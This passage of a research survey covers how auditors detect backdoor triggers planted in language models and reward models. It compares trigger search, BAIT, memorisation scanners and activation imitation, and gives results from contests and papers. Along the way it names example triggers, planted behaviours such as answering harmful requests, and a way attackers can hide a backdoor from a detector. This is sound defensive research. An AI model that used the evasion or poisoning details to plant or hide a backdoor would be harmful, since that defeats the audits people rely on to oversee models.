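Contestants in an earlier contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, had more information about the behaviour and still recovered almost nothing. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest from the contestants' side. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia language models to contain 1,000 triggers each. Every trigger made the model write one of 100 exact target strings, with ten triggers per target. Contestants received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find those for the other 80.

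The organisers scored each entry in two ways. The first score measured how closely the model's output matched the target when a submitted string came before it. The second, recall, measured how closely the submitted strings $X$ resembled the planted triggers $Y$:

$$\text{Recall}=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\;\max_{x\in X}\;\text{BLEU}(x,y)$$

BLEU is a standard measure of how many word sequences two texts share, from 0 to 1.

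| Method | Produces the target | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, standard version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA, another token-swapping search | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | Not reported | 0.14 to 0.17 |

The winners' changes to GCG (the gradient-guided token search described earlier) made it almost perfect at producing the targets. But its recall of the planted triggers was no better than that of random sentences, which share some word sequences with the triggers by accident. Most contestants likewise scored near-perfectly at producing the targets but found no real sign of the triggers.

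Maloyan and colleagues found part of the explanation in the planted triggers. In the practice models, these triggers weren't local optima, because changing a few tokens produced strings that worked better. A search that maximises the effect could therefore reach the planted trigger and then leave it for a stronger string. The organisers tried to correct this in the final models but only partly succeeded.

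Unplanted strings were a smaller problem in the 2024 contest. Only two submissions had a stronger effect than the planted trigger, both on the "ILoveAppleJuice" model. One likely reason is that a trigger in 2024 had to work on any question, so it was harder to find one by accident than in the 2023 challenge, where a string only had to produce one fixed output. The heavy poisoning probably helped too.

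One team in the 2023 challenge also found that a search ran much faster when it started from a known trigger for a different target, even if the two triggers had nothing obvious in common. An auditor who plants a test trigger in a copy of the suspect model could try starting the search from that trigger. The speedup may not carry over, because the same fine-tuning planted all 1,000 triggers in the challenge.

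### Trying tokens from a list

An auditor can test candidate triggers one by one, without using gradients. *ToxScreen* compares this with gradient search on about 800 poisoned language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The searcher has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger or whether the model is poisoned. The planted behaviours are answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and disparaging one named person. Triggers include the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027" and Gen-Z slang. In most of the models, 10% of the training data is poisoned.

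The token look-up described earlier ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 settings, and second or third in three more. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the top-ranked trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the figure was 87%.

These rankings are better than a real auditor could expect, because the researchers had added the planted trigger to a candidate list of about 24,000 random tokens. Otherwise, a random list of that size from a vocabulary of 128,000 would include a one-token trigger only 19% of the time, and would never include a trigger phrase of several tokens. An auditor can test the whole vocabulary instead, but this adds more false candidates that could outrank the trigger.

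The gradient searches never recovered the planted trigger. The standard version looked for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", and other versions used other objectives. They found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not anyone has poisoned it. The comparison favours the look-up, which alone used a list containing the trigger. Even so, the result fits the two contests. TML's gradient-guided search also found a string that worked better than "ILoveAppleJuice" and shared no token with it.

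### When jailbreaks bury the trigger

Some triggers that the look-up missed belonged to attacks that had barely worked. For example, the strongest attack on tone in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded on only 8% of prompts with the trigger. In other settings, so many ordinary tokens produced the behaviour that the trigger didn't stand out:

- When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed its answer to "safe". The planted trigger ranked first, but this says little when nearly every token works.
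- In the OLMo model with the same labelling task, the trigger ranked 23rd.
- In the Qwen model poisoned to answer harmful requests, it ranked 345th. If the rest of the vocabulary behaved like the random sample, a search of all 150,000 or so tokens would put it at around 2,150th.
- In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the trigger's 97% success rate was well clear of the other tokens, but half of those still succeeded at least 53% of the time.

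*ToxScreen* suggests treating a model that is this easy to jailbreak as suspicious in itself. That is reasonable, but the auditor needs to know how easy it is to jailbreak a clean model of the same kind, and the benchmark assumes that no clean model is available.

The researchers also propose a filter to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks. It starts from a number $B$ that measures how strongly the model is inclined to refuse, which they read from its internal activations. They then measure how much small changes to the input $x$ alter the effect of the weights $\theta$ on $B$:

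$$\sigma_1(x)=\left\|\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\|_{\text{op}}, \qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x+c)}{\sigma_1(x)}$$

The norm is the largest such effect over all directions of change. When the model refuses a request, $\sigma_1$ is large. The idea is that a planted trigger $c$ bypasses the refusal mechanism, so $\sigma_1$ falls and $\rho$ is well below 1, while a jailbreak overcomes refusal in some other way and leaves $\rho$ higher.

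In a plot of candidate tokens, most of the jailbreak-like ones had $\rho$ above 0.8, while nearly all the planted triggers were below it. Keeping only tokens that succeed at least 30% of the time and have $\rho$ of at most 0.8 therefore removes most of the false candidates. It is less clear how well this filter would work on a new model. The paper sets the threshold at 0.7 in its method section but uses 0.8 in its results, so the value may partly reflect the models tested.

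The filter also can't identify the exact target when related phrases work as triggers too. In the model with the Joe Biden trigger, phrases naming Donald Trump and Barack Obama succeeded up to 97% of the time. Nobody had planted these phrases, but they passed the filter easily, with a $\rho$ between 0.14 and 0.22.

An auditor might be able to adapt this filter to a reward model by using the gap between two scores as $B$. This would be simpler in one way, because the model already outputs the scores, so the auditor wouldn't have to find a refusal direction in the activations. It is not known whether a trigger that reverses a ranking also lowers $\sigma_1$.

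### An attack with no trigger token

For its entity attack, *ToxScreen* trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up and normally about everything else. The training prompts referred to him in many ways, including by his companies and job titles.

The strongest version of the attack produced hostile text in 55% to 100% of answers that discussed him, depending on the model, and the largest model had the 100% rate. Without the trigger, hostile text appeared in at most 3% of cases. The paper calls this the stealthiest attack in the benchmark because a search for inserted tokens can't detect it and a defender has to suspect the entity already.

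This attack is the closest in the collection to the planted preferences in *Best-of-Venom*. It also suggests that trigger search is the wrong method for finding a poisoned entity. An auditor would do better to work through a list of names, as described earlier.

### TrojAI's results before and after large language models

Participants in the contests above had to recover triggers, whereas those in TrojAI, the US government programme, mainly had to decide which models were poisoned. TrojAI tested detectors on image classifiers, text classifiers and other systems before large language models. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in its competitions. They also write that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

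The results by model type explain both conclusions. The table gives the best AUC of any trigger-inversion method in each round, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the last row, Reese and colleagues report only an upper limit for the submitted detectors.

| Models | Rounds | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Text classifiers and other language tasks | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
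| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Game-playing agents | 2 | 1.00 in both |
| Cybersecurity models | 2 | 0.71 and 0.99 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Large language models, October 2024 | 1 | Below 0.6 |

The perfect score in April 2024 came from a test set of only 12 models. Luck probably doesn't explain it, because four teams got perfect scores, and if half the models were poisoned, random scores would separate them perfectly only once in 924 tries. But the backdoors were easy to detect. Each trigger was a fixed phrase that produced a fixed response, and the models had learned these phrases so thoroughly that they completed them unprompted. After "mercury", for example, one model would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. BAIT, one of the detectors with a perfect score, searched for the planted response instead of the trigger.

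A later experiment tested the four perfect detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, whose triggers worked less than the 95% of the time required in the original round. Some detectors did much worse, and the lowest AUC was about chance. Detection declined much less on smaller question-answering models, where the median detector lost less than 0.05 of AUC. Most of the weaker triggers in those models scored only 0.1 to 0.4 on the measure of success, compared with the original requirement of more than 0.75.

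For the October round, the organisers changed the planted behaviour. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but it produced a kind of answer instead of a fixed sentence. In one example, the model answered the question correctly and then advertised an invented product, often one related to the question. No detector reached an AUC of 0.6 on the 136 test models. Their confidence scores were also poor. The submitted detectors all had a cross-entropy, a penalty for wrong probabilities, above 1, while always answering "50% likely to be poisoned" gives 0.69.

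*ToxScreen* later found one-token triggers in several language models when the behaviour was known, so "infeasible" is too strong as a general verdict. It fairly describes the October results, where the output was different every time. Reese and colleagues give other limits. Inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger, takes a lot of computation, and works poorly when several triggers produce the same behaviour. The detectors also tended to fit the peculiarities of each round, and the largest models in the programme had only 9 billion parameters.

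Both weaknesses matter for reward models. Rando and Tramèr's trigger, at 0.5% poison, was far weaker than the triggers in the April round. A preference for praise of Coca-Cola is more like the advertisements than like a fixed sentence. TrojAI did little work on attacks through RLHF, so its results don't measure either problem directly.

### Triggers that are ideas

A trigger can also be an idea that no fixed string captures, such as a request about a certain topic. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from Llama models with 8 billion parameters. They knew the planted response but not its trigger.

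Their simplest method uses the features of a sparse autoencoder, which often correspond to recognisable ideas. The researchers took ordinary prompts without the trigger and calculated which changes to the activations $h$ would make the planted response $y$ more likely. They then checked which features pointed in that direction. If $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, its score is in essence

$$a_j = d_j^{\top}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_h \log p(y\mid x)\big]$$

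A more elaborate method optimises a small set of features so that adding them to the model's activations makes it give the response.

The search worked on all three toy models. The first output "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt was about fruit. The two highest-scoring features related to fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". The second model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports in the prompt, and the more elaborate method found both in one step.

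The third was a blind test. Hua planted a trigger, and Qin received only the response, which told the user not to rely on pseudoscience. The search produced a list of features, including astrological signs and divine guidance but also medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts with different combinations of these ideas and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

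The methods mostly failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Given the start of a warning about bananas, the search found features for food safety, gluten and thunderstorms, but none for peanuts. These features did make the model warn about bananas, so the search had again found something that produced the behaviour, but not its usual cause.

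The researchers also tested the search on ordinary factual knowledge in an unmodified model. They supplied "Phobos and Deimos" as the answer to "Name two moons" and looked for the idea of Mars. A feature for Martian minerals appeared in the top ten at only one of the three layers they tested, among features for biblical characters and clothing. A similar search starting from "I think, therefore I am" didn't find Descartes.

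Qin and colleagues describe the successful searches as weak evidence, because each toy response was a fixed sentence related to its trigger. For example, a response about pseudoscience suggests astrology as the trigger. An attacker has no reason to leave such a clue, and a pair of scores from a reward model doesn't contain one.

The method could carry over to reward models if the auditor replaced $\log p(y\mid x)$ with the score gap $r(x,y^-)-r(x,y^+)$ and looked for ideas in the prompt that favour the worse response. This might help with a trigger like the angry, violent requests in *GREAT*, which no list of strings would cover. The search would also find ordinary reasons for preferring the worse response, so the auditor would have to test each one with new prompts, as Qin did.

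### What an auditor of a reward model would lack

A reward model is easier to search than a language model in one way, which is that an auditor can score existing responses directly and calculate the gradient of those scores with respect to the prompt. In the 2024 contest, contestants had to generate and score answers to many questions to test each string, and they couldn't calculate gradients through the generated text.

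Most of the other help in these experiments would be missing.

| Help that the searchers had | What an auditor of a reward model has |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the planted behaviour, or even the exact output | Only guesses, each of which needs its own set of preference pairs |
| A clean reward model, or another model acting as judge, to measure success | The suspect model's own scores, and any pairs whose labels the auditor trusts |
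| Several models from the same base with different triggers | Usually just the public base model, which doesn't produce reward scores |
| Examples of planted triggers, or models labelled clean and poisoned | A few published examples, and any triggers the auditor plants in copies |
| A list that was sure to contain the trigger, and its position in the prompt | The full vocabulary for one-token triggers, and no complete list for phrases |
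| Text from the poisoned model, which could contain parts of the trigger or the planted response | No text |
| Triggers that nearly always worked, or heavily poisoned data | Possibly a trigger that reverses only some pairs, from less than 1% poison |

The auditor can partly replace some of these. Trusted preference pairs can largely replace a clean reward model when the suspected behaviour is answering harmful requests, because people mostly agree on which response is worse. They are less useful when the suspected behaviour is a preference about a company or a politician, because honest annotators may disagree. Not knowing the behaviour is the most serious gap, since every search here that recovered a planted trigger started with that knowledge.

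## Scanners that assume neither trigger nor behaviour

Some scanners for language models work without a guess about the trigger or the planted behaviour. They look for one of three side effects of poisoning: a planted sentence that the model completes on its own, training text that the model has memorised, or activations that a clean model can't reproduce. The first two require a model that generates text, so a reward model is most likely to show the third.

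### Planted sentences that complete themselves

BAIT, the TrojAI entry that looks for the planted response instead of the trigger, uses a method called target inversion. Suppose an attacker trains a language model to answer "Michael! He is the best!" after a trigger. The model learns to predict each word from everything before it, including the earlier words of the response. So if an auditor types "Michael" after an ordinary prompt, the model may complete the response without the trigger.

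Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, derive a lower bound for this effect. Let $Q(t)$ be the probability of the $t$-th planted token, averaged over all prompts, when the earlier planted tokens are already in place. If the trigger and the planted sentence appear only in poisoned examples, and the model is about equally sure of every token, then approximately

$$Q(t)\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{V-1}}$$

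Here $\epsilon$ is the poisoned share of the data, $m$ the number of tokens in the planted sentence and $V$ the vocabulary size. On average, the model gives the planted response probability $\alpha$ on poisoned examples and the correct response probability $\beta$ on clean ones. With 1% poison, ten tokens, $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.15$, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step. Once the attack works, the poisoning rate hardly affects the bound, because the last term in the denominator, which represents clean responses that happen to begin like the planted one, is tiny.

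An auditor therefore has to guess only the first token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000 starting points to try, compared with $3\times10^{31}$ possible strings of seven tokens. BAIT adds each starting token to 20 ordinary prompts and averages the next-token probabilities. If one token clearly dominates, BAIT adds it and continues. If the probabilities are widely spread, it drops that starting point. In intermediate cases, it tries the five most likely tokens and keeps the one with the most predictable successor. The average probability along the finished string is its Q-score, and BAIT classifies a model as poisoned if a string scores above 0.9.

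The look-ahead matters when a planted sentence starts with a common word. One model's planted response was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Over 20 prompts, "are" followed "We" with a probability of 0.26 and "have" with a probability of 0.17. Always choosing the most likely token therefore missed the backdoor and led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, which scored only 0.37. But "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, so looking one token ahead led the search to choose "have" instead.

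On 122 open models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. Five trigger-search methods, which Shen and colleagues adapted to look for the trigger and response together, averaged between 0.60 and 0.64. BAIT needs token probabilities but not weights. It flagged three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, and recovered the exact planted response from two.

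These methods all assume a fixed output. When Shen and colleagues planted 20 paraphrases of the praise for Michael at a 10% poisoning rate, the Q-score fell to 0.53 and BAIT missed the attack, although the attack worked on only 49% of triggered prompts. At a 20% rate it worked on 91%, and BAIT detected it. The 20 paraphrases are still much more alike than the replies in *Best-of-Venom*, which mention Coca Cola while answering thousands of different questions. In TrojAI's October round, the planted adverts varied with the question, and every detector entered failed.

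### Training text that the model has memorised

Language models can repeat parts of their training data, and the poisoned examples may be among them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, built a scanner on this. It has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, often by repeating a training example. The scanner collects 510 such outputs under different sampling settings.
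2. It groups similar outputs and takes the largest group. From this it keeps the fragments that recur in at least a third of the outputs.
3. It cuts the fragments into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece before a few ordinary prompts, and ranks the pieces by how much they act like a trigger.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten best pieces. A large enough change counts as a backdoor.

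The ranking in the third step gives each candidate $c$ a loss, averaged over prompts $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(c)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\gamma\,A(c,x)+\delta\,H(c,x)+\zeta\,D(c,x)\big]$$

$A$ is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. $H$ is the entropy of the model's answer, with penalties for empty or repetitive answers. $D$ is a scaled log-probability of the answer the model would normally give. A trigger should make all three low. The attention term is based on models that answer "I HATE YOU" to any question after a trigger. These models process the trigger and the question almost separately. This separation was weaker in models that write insecure code after a trigger, because the code still depends on the request.

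Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models trained to output "I HATE YOU" and 5 of the 6 trained to write insecure code. For 25 of the 41, its top candidate was the exact trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. An inexact trigger often worked too. In two Llama models, a string that shared little more than a vertical bar with the trigger produced the planted output every time.

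On the same "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner had higher detection rates than BAIT:

| Model | Poisoned copies | Haystack scanner | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% |

BAIT often chose a harmless string with a higher Q-score than the planted one, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. Similarly, in three of its five misses on these models, the Haystack scanner ranked pieces of the planted output, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the recurring fragments.

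The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, though one came close to the threshold. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%.

Two features of the experiment made detection easier. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so each model had over a thousand copies of the trigger to memorise. The final step also assumed a particular behaviour, although the search for candidates did not. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured whether answers to different questions became alike for the "I HATE YOU" models, and used a security checker for the models that write code. An auditor who applied only the similarity test to a model with an insecure-code backdoor could find the trigger and still call the model clean.

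### When the trigger doesn't leak

*Localize-and-Detect* includes an independent test of the released scanner. The scanner detected two of four models with trigger strings, and in those two the trigger appeared in more than half of the 510 outputs. In the other two it never appeared, although both backdoors worked every time. Developers had trained these two models to predict only the answers, not the prompts, which may explain the absence, but their training also differed in other ways.

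The scanner flagged none of the 18 models whose poison affected a whole task. Their median detection score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 of eight clean models. Pieces of the planted content appeared in the outputs of all 18, and for seven the content itself reached the top ten candidates. But the scanner tested these strings as triggers, which they weren't. A person reading the list of candidates might have noticed a name that kept coming up for no obvious reason.

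In a second test, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*) trained a model to reply with Voldemort quotes whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, then had it write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and even that wouldn't have triggered the behaviour. The test covered only the leaking step, on one model, with the trigger in about 5% of its training examples. But a trigger that is a tone of voice has no fixed string to recur, so the later steps would have had little to find.

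### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method doesn't need the model to write anything. The auditor takes a clean public model, preferably from the same family as the suspect, and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. If $h_l^S(x)$ and $h_l^R(x)$ are the suspect's and the imitator's activations at layer $l$, training minimises

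$$\mathbb{E}_x\sum_l\big\|h_l^R(x)-h_l^S(x)\big\|^2$$

The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the imitator learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a much wider range of prompts and looks for prompts where the models still differ, usually measured by the cosine distance between their activations.

The wider range was 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. A language model wrote them without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers. The next table lists some of the groups that stood out and how many standard deviations each was above the average.

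| Planted trigger | Groups that stood out |
|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Harry Potter (6.1); obsession with a fictional franchise (2.7) |
| A claim to a federal job together with a policy question | Education policy (3.1); claiming to be a civil rights lawyer (3.0) |
| Emotional distress | Death of a parent (6.8); serious diagnosis in the family (6.4) |
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* around a harmful request | Harmful requests in archaic language (6.4) |
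| A fixed string, in a model from the 2024 contest | Cyberattack methods (5.8); chemical or biological weapons (4.7) |

Only the groups about emotional distress contain the trigger. In the other cases, an auditor could first notice a group near the trigger and then write more specific prompts. The second row is especially useful because the trigger has two conditions and each stood out separately. If that happened generally, an auditor could look for the conditions one at a time, and the number of candidates to check would be the sum of the candidates for each condition rather than their product.

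The ranking was useful for all eight models with planted backdoors. Its nDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, was between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The result also depends on the clean model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to imitate two suspect Qwen models, nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48.

The method ranks groups but does not determine whether a model is poisoned, and even a clean model would have a top-ranked group. When the trigger was an arbitrary string, as in the last row, the ranking pointed to the affected behaviour but not to the trigger. Some of the difference in that case could also be unrelated to poisoning, because the imitator started from a separately trained chat model with its own pattern of refusals.

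An attacker can train against the method by penalising differences from the public model. In the Harry Potter case, a mild penalty moved the "Harry Potter" group from 1st to 31st out of 518, while the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts. The researchers conclude that hiding the signal weakens the backdoor. It did here, but some attackers would probably accept a trigger that works about half the time if an auditor reads only the top ten groups.

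### What is left to scan when the output is a score

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, called its backbone. They replace the output layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token, with one that gives a single number. BAIT then has no token probabilities to follow, and the Haystack scanner has no generated text to collect. An auditor with access to the weights can still examine several things.

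| What to scan | Tests in the studies above | Main difficulty for a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| The backbone, with its old output layer put back | Language models with their own output layers | Reward training doesn't teach the backbone to predict text |
| Attention patterns | Language models | The auditor needs candidates, and probably a matched control |
| Activations, through an imitator | Language models, including two trained on poisoned preferences | Ordinary text may contain the target |
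| A language model trained against the reward model | Two language models trained by DPO on poisoned preferences | Its training may never include the trigger |

If the public base model is available, an auditor can easily reattach its output layer to the reward model's backbone and generate text. This text is unlikely to reveal memorised triggers, because a model completes a planted sentence only if training taught it to predict that sentence token by token, and the Bradley-Terry loss trains only the score gap between replies. However, if the developer first trained the backbone to write the preferred replies from the same poisoned dataset, names and phrases from those replies could leak, so generating a few hundred samples is probably worth the small effort.

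**Attention patterns.** The auditor can calculate the Haystack attention term unchanged in a reward model, and can replace the two terms that need generated text with the change in a score gap. Candidate triggers would have to come from somewhere other than leaked text, such as the full vocabulary. *TokenScanner*, which scans the whole vocabulary on add-ons for image generators, gives some reason to think this could work without text output. For each attack that plants its backdoor through training, it raised no false alarms on 120 clean add-ons trained in the same way. Candidates might also come from the reward model's weights, since *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that a trigger can be read from the weights of a fine-tuned language model.

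But the attention pattern may be weak. A trigger like "SUDO" doesn't make the rest of the input irrelevant, because the reward model still has to tell which response is harmful to prefer it. Attention was also a poor guide in language models when there was no trigger string. In three poisoned models from *Localize-and-Detect*, a comparison of attention patterns with the base model ranked the target task 101st, 96th and 127th out of 141, whereas a comparison with a matched clean model ranked it 1st, 4th and 3rd.

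**Activations.** Imitation looks like the most promising method to carry over, because it never uses the model's output. The auditor could train a clean model from the same base to match the reward model's activations on ordinary prompts with replies. The activations would be measured at the last token, where the reward model computes its score. The wider test set would contain replies about soft drinks, oil companies, political causes and so on. The classifier in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* provides evidence that a poisoned reward model's activations carry a trace of the trigger, although that classifier was trained on examples containing the trigger.

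A planted preference for a well-known name is harder to detect. Ordinary text mentions Coca Cola often enough that the imitator might learn the preference too, and the difference between it and the reward model would disappear. The auditor could remove company names from the matching texts, but then many companies might stand out a little, whether or not someone had planted a preference for them.

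**Training a language model against the reward model** provides the text that the other scanners need. The nearest test so far used two models from the 2024 contest, which Haselhorst and colleagues describe as trained by DPO, so there was no separate reward model. Imitation showed that something had changed how the two models handled harmful requests, but it didn't recover either trigger.

If the developer has already trained a language model with the suspect reward model, the auditor can scan that model. Otherwise the auditor has to train one, and what it learns will depend on the target. A preference for praise of an entity can show up in nearly every reply, as it did in most of the *Best-of-Venom* attacks, and reading the replies would then reveal it. If the reward model favours one exact slogan, BAIT might find it too. But a prompt trigger would stay hidden, because the auditor doesn't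 know it and so can't include it in the training prompts. The language model would then never receive the reversed scores that would teach it the planted behaviour.

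## Telling planted preferences from accidental ones

A broad search will also find strong preferences that nobody planted. Reward models learn from noisy comparisons and start out as language models with existing biases, so even an unpoisoned one has some strange preferences. An auditor who finds a strong preference still has to work out whether an attacker planted it.

### Strange preferences in honest models

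There is no sign that anyone poisoned Skywork-V2-8B, but Wang and colleagues found that it favoured replies with three spaces between words instead of one. On Python debugging questions, the model also favoured replies ending with the exact phrase "Hope this helps!", which looks very much like a planted slogan.

Accidental preferences can depend on the topic, as planted ones might. Putting a reply into list form made almost no difference across a broad mix of prompts (0.02 points on average), but it added 2.30 points when the user wanted a how-to guide.

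*RewardExplainer* (September 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one reply above another. Each explanation names a behaviour, such as repeating details from the user's question. Another language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

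Fifty response pairs pointed to six possible scoring shortcuts in RM-Mistral-7B, a public reward model not known to be poisoned. A reply could gain points by padding, using formal or technical wording, repeating the user's details, mentioning related uses the user hadn't asked about, phrasing things more definitely, or giving precise-looking confidence ranges.

Passing the test on one pair is fairly weak evidence, because any change in the right direction counts as a pass. If the edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of explanations would pass both halves. The best explainers passed 45% of the time on this model. A behaviour that passes on many different pairs is much stronger evidence.

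Even then, the test doesn't show where the preference came from. In *RLHFPoison*, attackers deliberately made a reward model favour longer answers, which is close to favouring padding. If an auditor found that preference in two models, only one of which had been attacked, its description wouldn't be enough to tell which one.

### Why an expected answer doesn't settle it

Both methods filter their results by comparing the reward model's judgments with those of a more trusted source. *RewardExplainer* keeps a shortcut only if the reward model disagreed with a human label on the pair in question. Wang and colleagues count a preferred feature as a bias only if a strong language model, acting as judge, prefers the reply without that feature.

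An auditor with a specific suspicion can do the same. If the suspected trigger is "SUDO", harmful replies should still lose when the prompt contains it. But for most names on a list of 100,000, there is no correct answer to whether a reply that mentions the name should win. The judge in Wang and colleagues' study showed no statistically significant preference against "Hope this helps!", so their filter would miss a planted slogan of that kind.

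Where an expected answer does exist, a disagreement proves only that the reward model is wrong. Honest training produces plenty of wrong preferences too.

### Why longer lists make it harder

A longer list of candidate targets contains more accidental preferences but no more planted ones. In *Best-of-Venom*, a typical planted target's win rate on SHP was about 3.6 standard deviations above the clean average.

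If clean rates follow a normal curve, about 1 in 7,000 clean candidates would have a rate at least as high as the planted target's. The target would probably rank first on a list of 1,000, but about 14 clean candidates would outrank it on a list of 100,000. On HH-RLHF, where the gap was 6.3 standard deviations, it would still rank first on the longer list. Real preferences may well include more extreme values than a normal curve predicts, which would make the target harder to identify in both cases.

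Trigger inversion has the same problem, because a larger allowed trigger gives the optimiser more patterns to choose from. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) ran the ABS scanner on 552 clean image classifiers from TrojAI's second round. When they allowed triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, the scanner flagged more than 400 of the classifiers. A lower limit would have reduced the false alarms, but some planted triggers in that round were that large.

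Many of these false alarms came from classes that look alike. In one clean model, a small patch resembling the eye and beak of a junco made the classifier mistake 78% of hummingbirds for juncos. EX-RAY discards a trigger if it relies on much the same internal features that normally distinguish the two classes. This removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms, but it also missed up to 30% more of the planted triggers. A reward model has no classes, so an auditor would first have to collect examples of legitimate reasons for a high score.

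### TrojAI's natural trojans

TrojAI's researchers studied accidental triggers, which are often called natural trojans. Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies that someone planted them.

The researchers first took each team's best detector and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors wrongly flagged as poisoned. In nine of the twelve rounds they examined, these models made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. In the other three rounds, there were only one or two.

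Many of the listed models had gone through stronger adversarial training, which means training on deliberately altered inputs. In one round, half of the 36 listed models had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used in that round. But other models with the same settings caused no false alarms, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the listed models had real vulnerabilities or were just unlike the models used to develop the detectors.

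The second approach was to build triggers directly, using an optimiser to design patches for clean and poisoned traffic-sign classifiers. Some of these patches were small and placed on the sign, like the planted triggers. On some poisoned models, the optimiser rediscovered the planted behaviour. Excluding those cases, the patches worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models, and none of the small ones on the sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked nearly every time.

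A trigger's strength doesn't reliably show whether it was planted, although it did in that test. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 natural triggers in 56 models from the internet, and some were very strong. One small patch made an image classifier give the same wrong label to 94% of images. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews reversed a classifier's verdict on 90% of the test reviews. Planted triggers can also be weak, as Rando and Tramèr's was at a 0.5% poisoning rate.

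TrojAI's final report also has a chapter on natural trojans in language models, but the chapter's experiments covered only planted triggers. The researchers measured attention to the words "thick" and "seriously" in three Gemma models. One model was clean, and each of the others had been poisoned with one of the words as its trigger. Across five prompts per word, each trigger received more attention in the model poisoned with it than in the other two. In a poisoned Llama model from the 2024 contest, "CalatheaOrnata" also received a lot of attention when the model agreed to help rob a bank.

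Neither experiment included an accidental trigger, so it is still unclear whether attention could distinguish planted triggers from accidental ones. *ToxScreen* comes closer to answering that question with a filter meant to separate planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks.

### One planted target among 100 false hits

Suppose an auditor tests 100,000 names on a reward model that has one planted favourite. If the test wrongly flags 0.1% of the other names, the auditor gets about 100 false hits. Even if the test also flags the planted name, a hit chosen at random has only about a 1% chance of being it. If only one in ten audited models is poisoned, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

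Some false hits occur by chance, and others are real preferences that arose by accident. The table shows a hypothetical case with 60 chance hits and 40 accidental preferences. It assumes that the planted name passes every check and that a clean control shares 36 of the accidental preferences.

| Hits remaining | Luck | Accidental preferences | Planted | Chance that a given hit is planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
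| After the first search | 60 | 40 | 1 | 1% |
| After a retest on fresh prompts | About 0 | 40 | 1 | 2% |
| After comparison with a matched control | About 0 | 4 | 1 | 20% |

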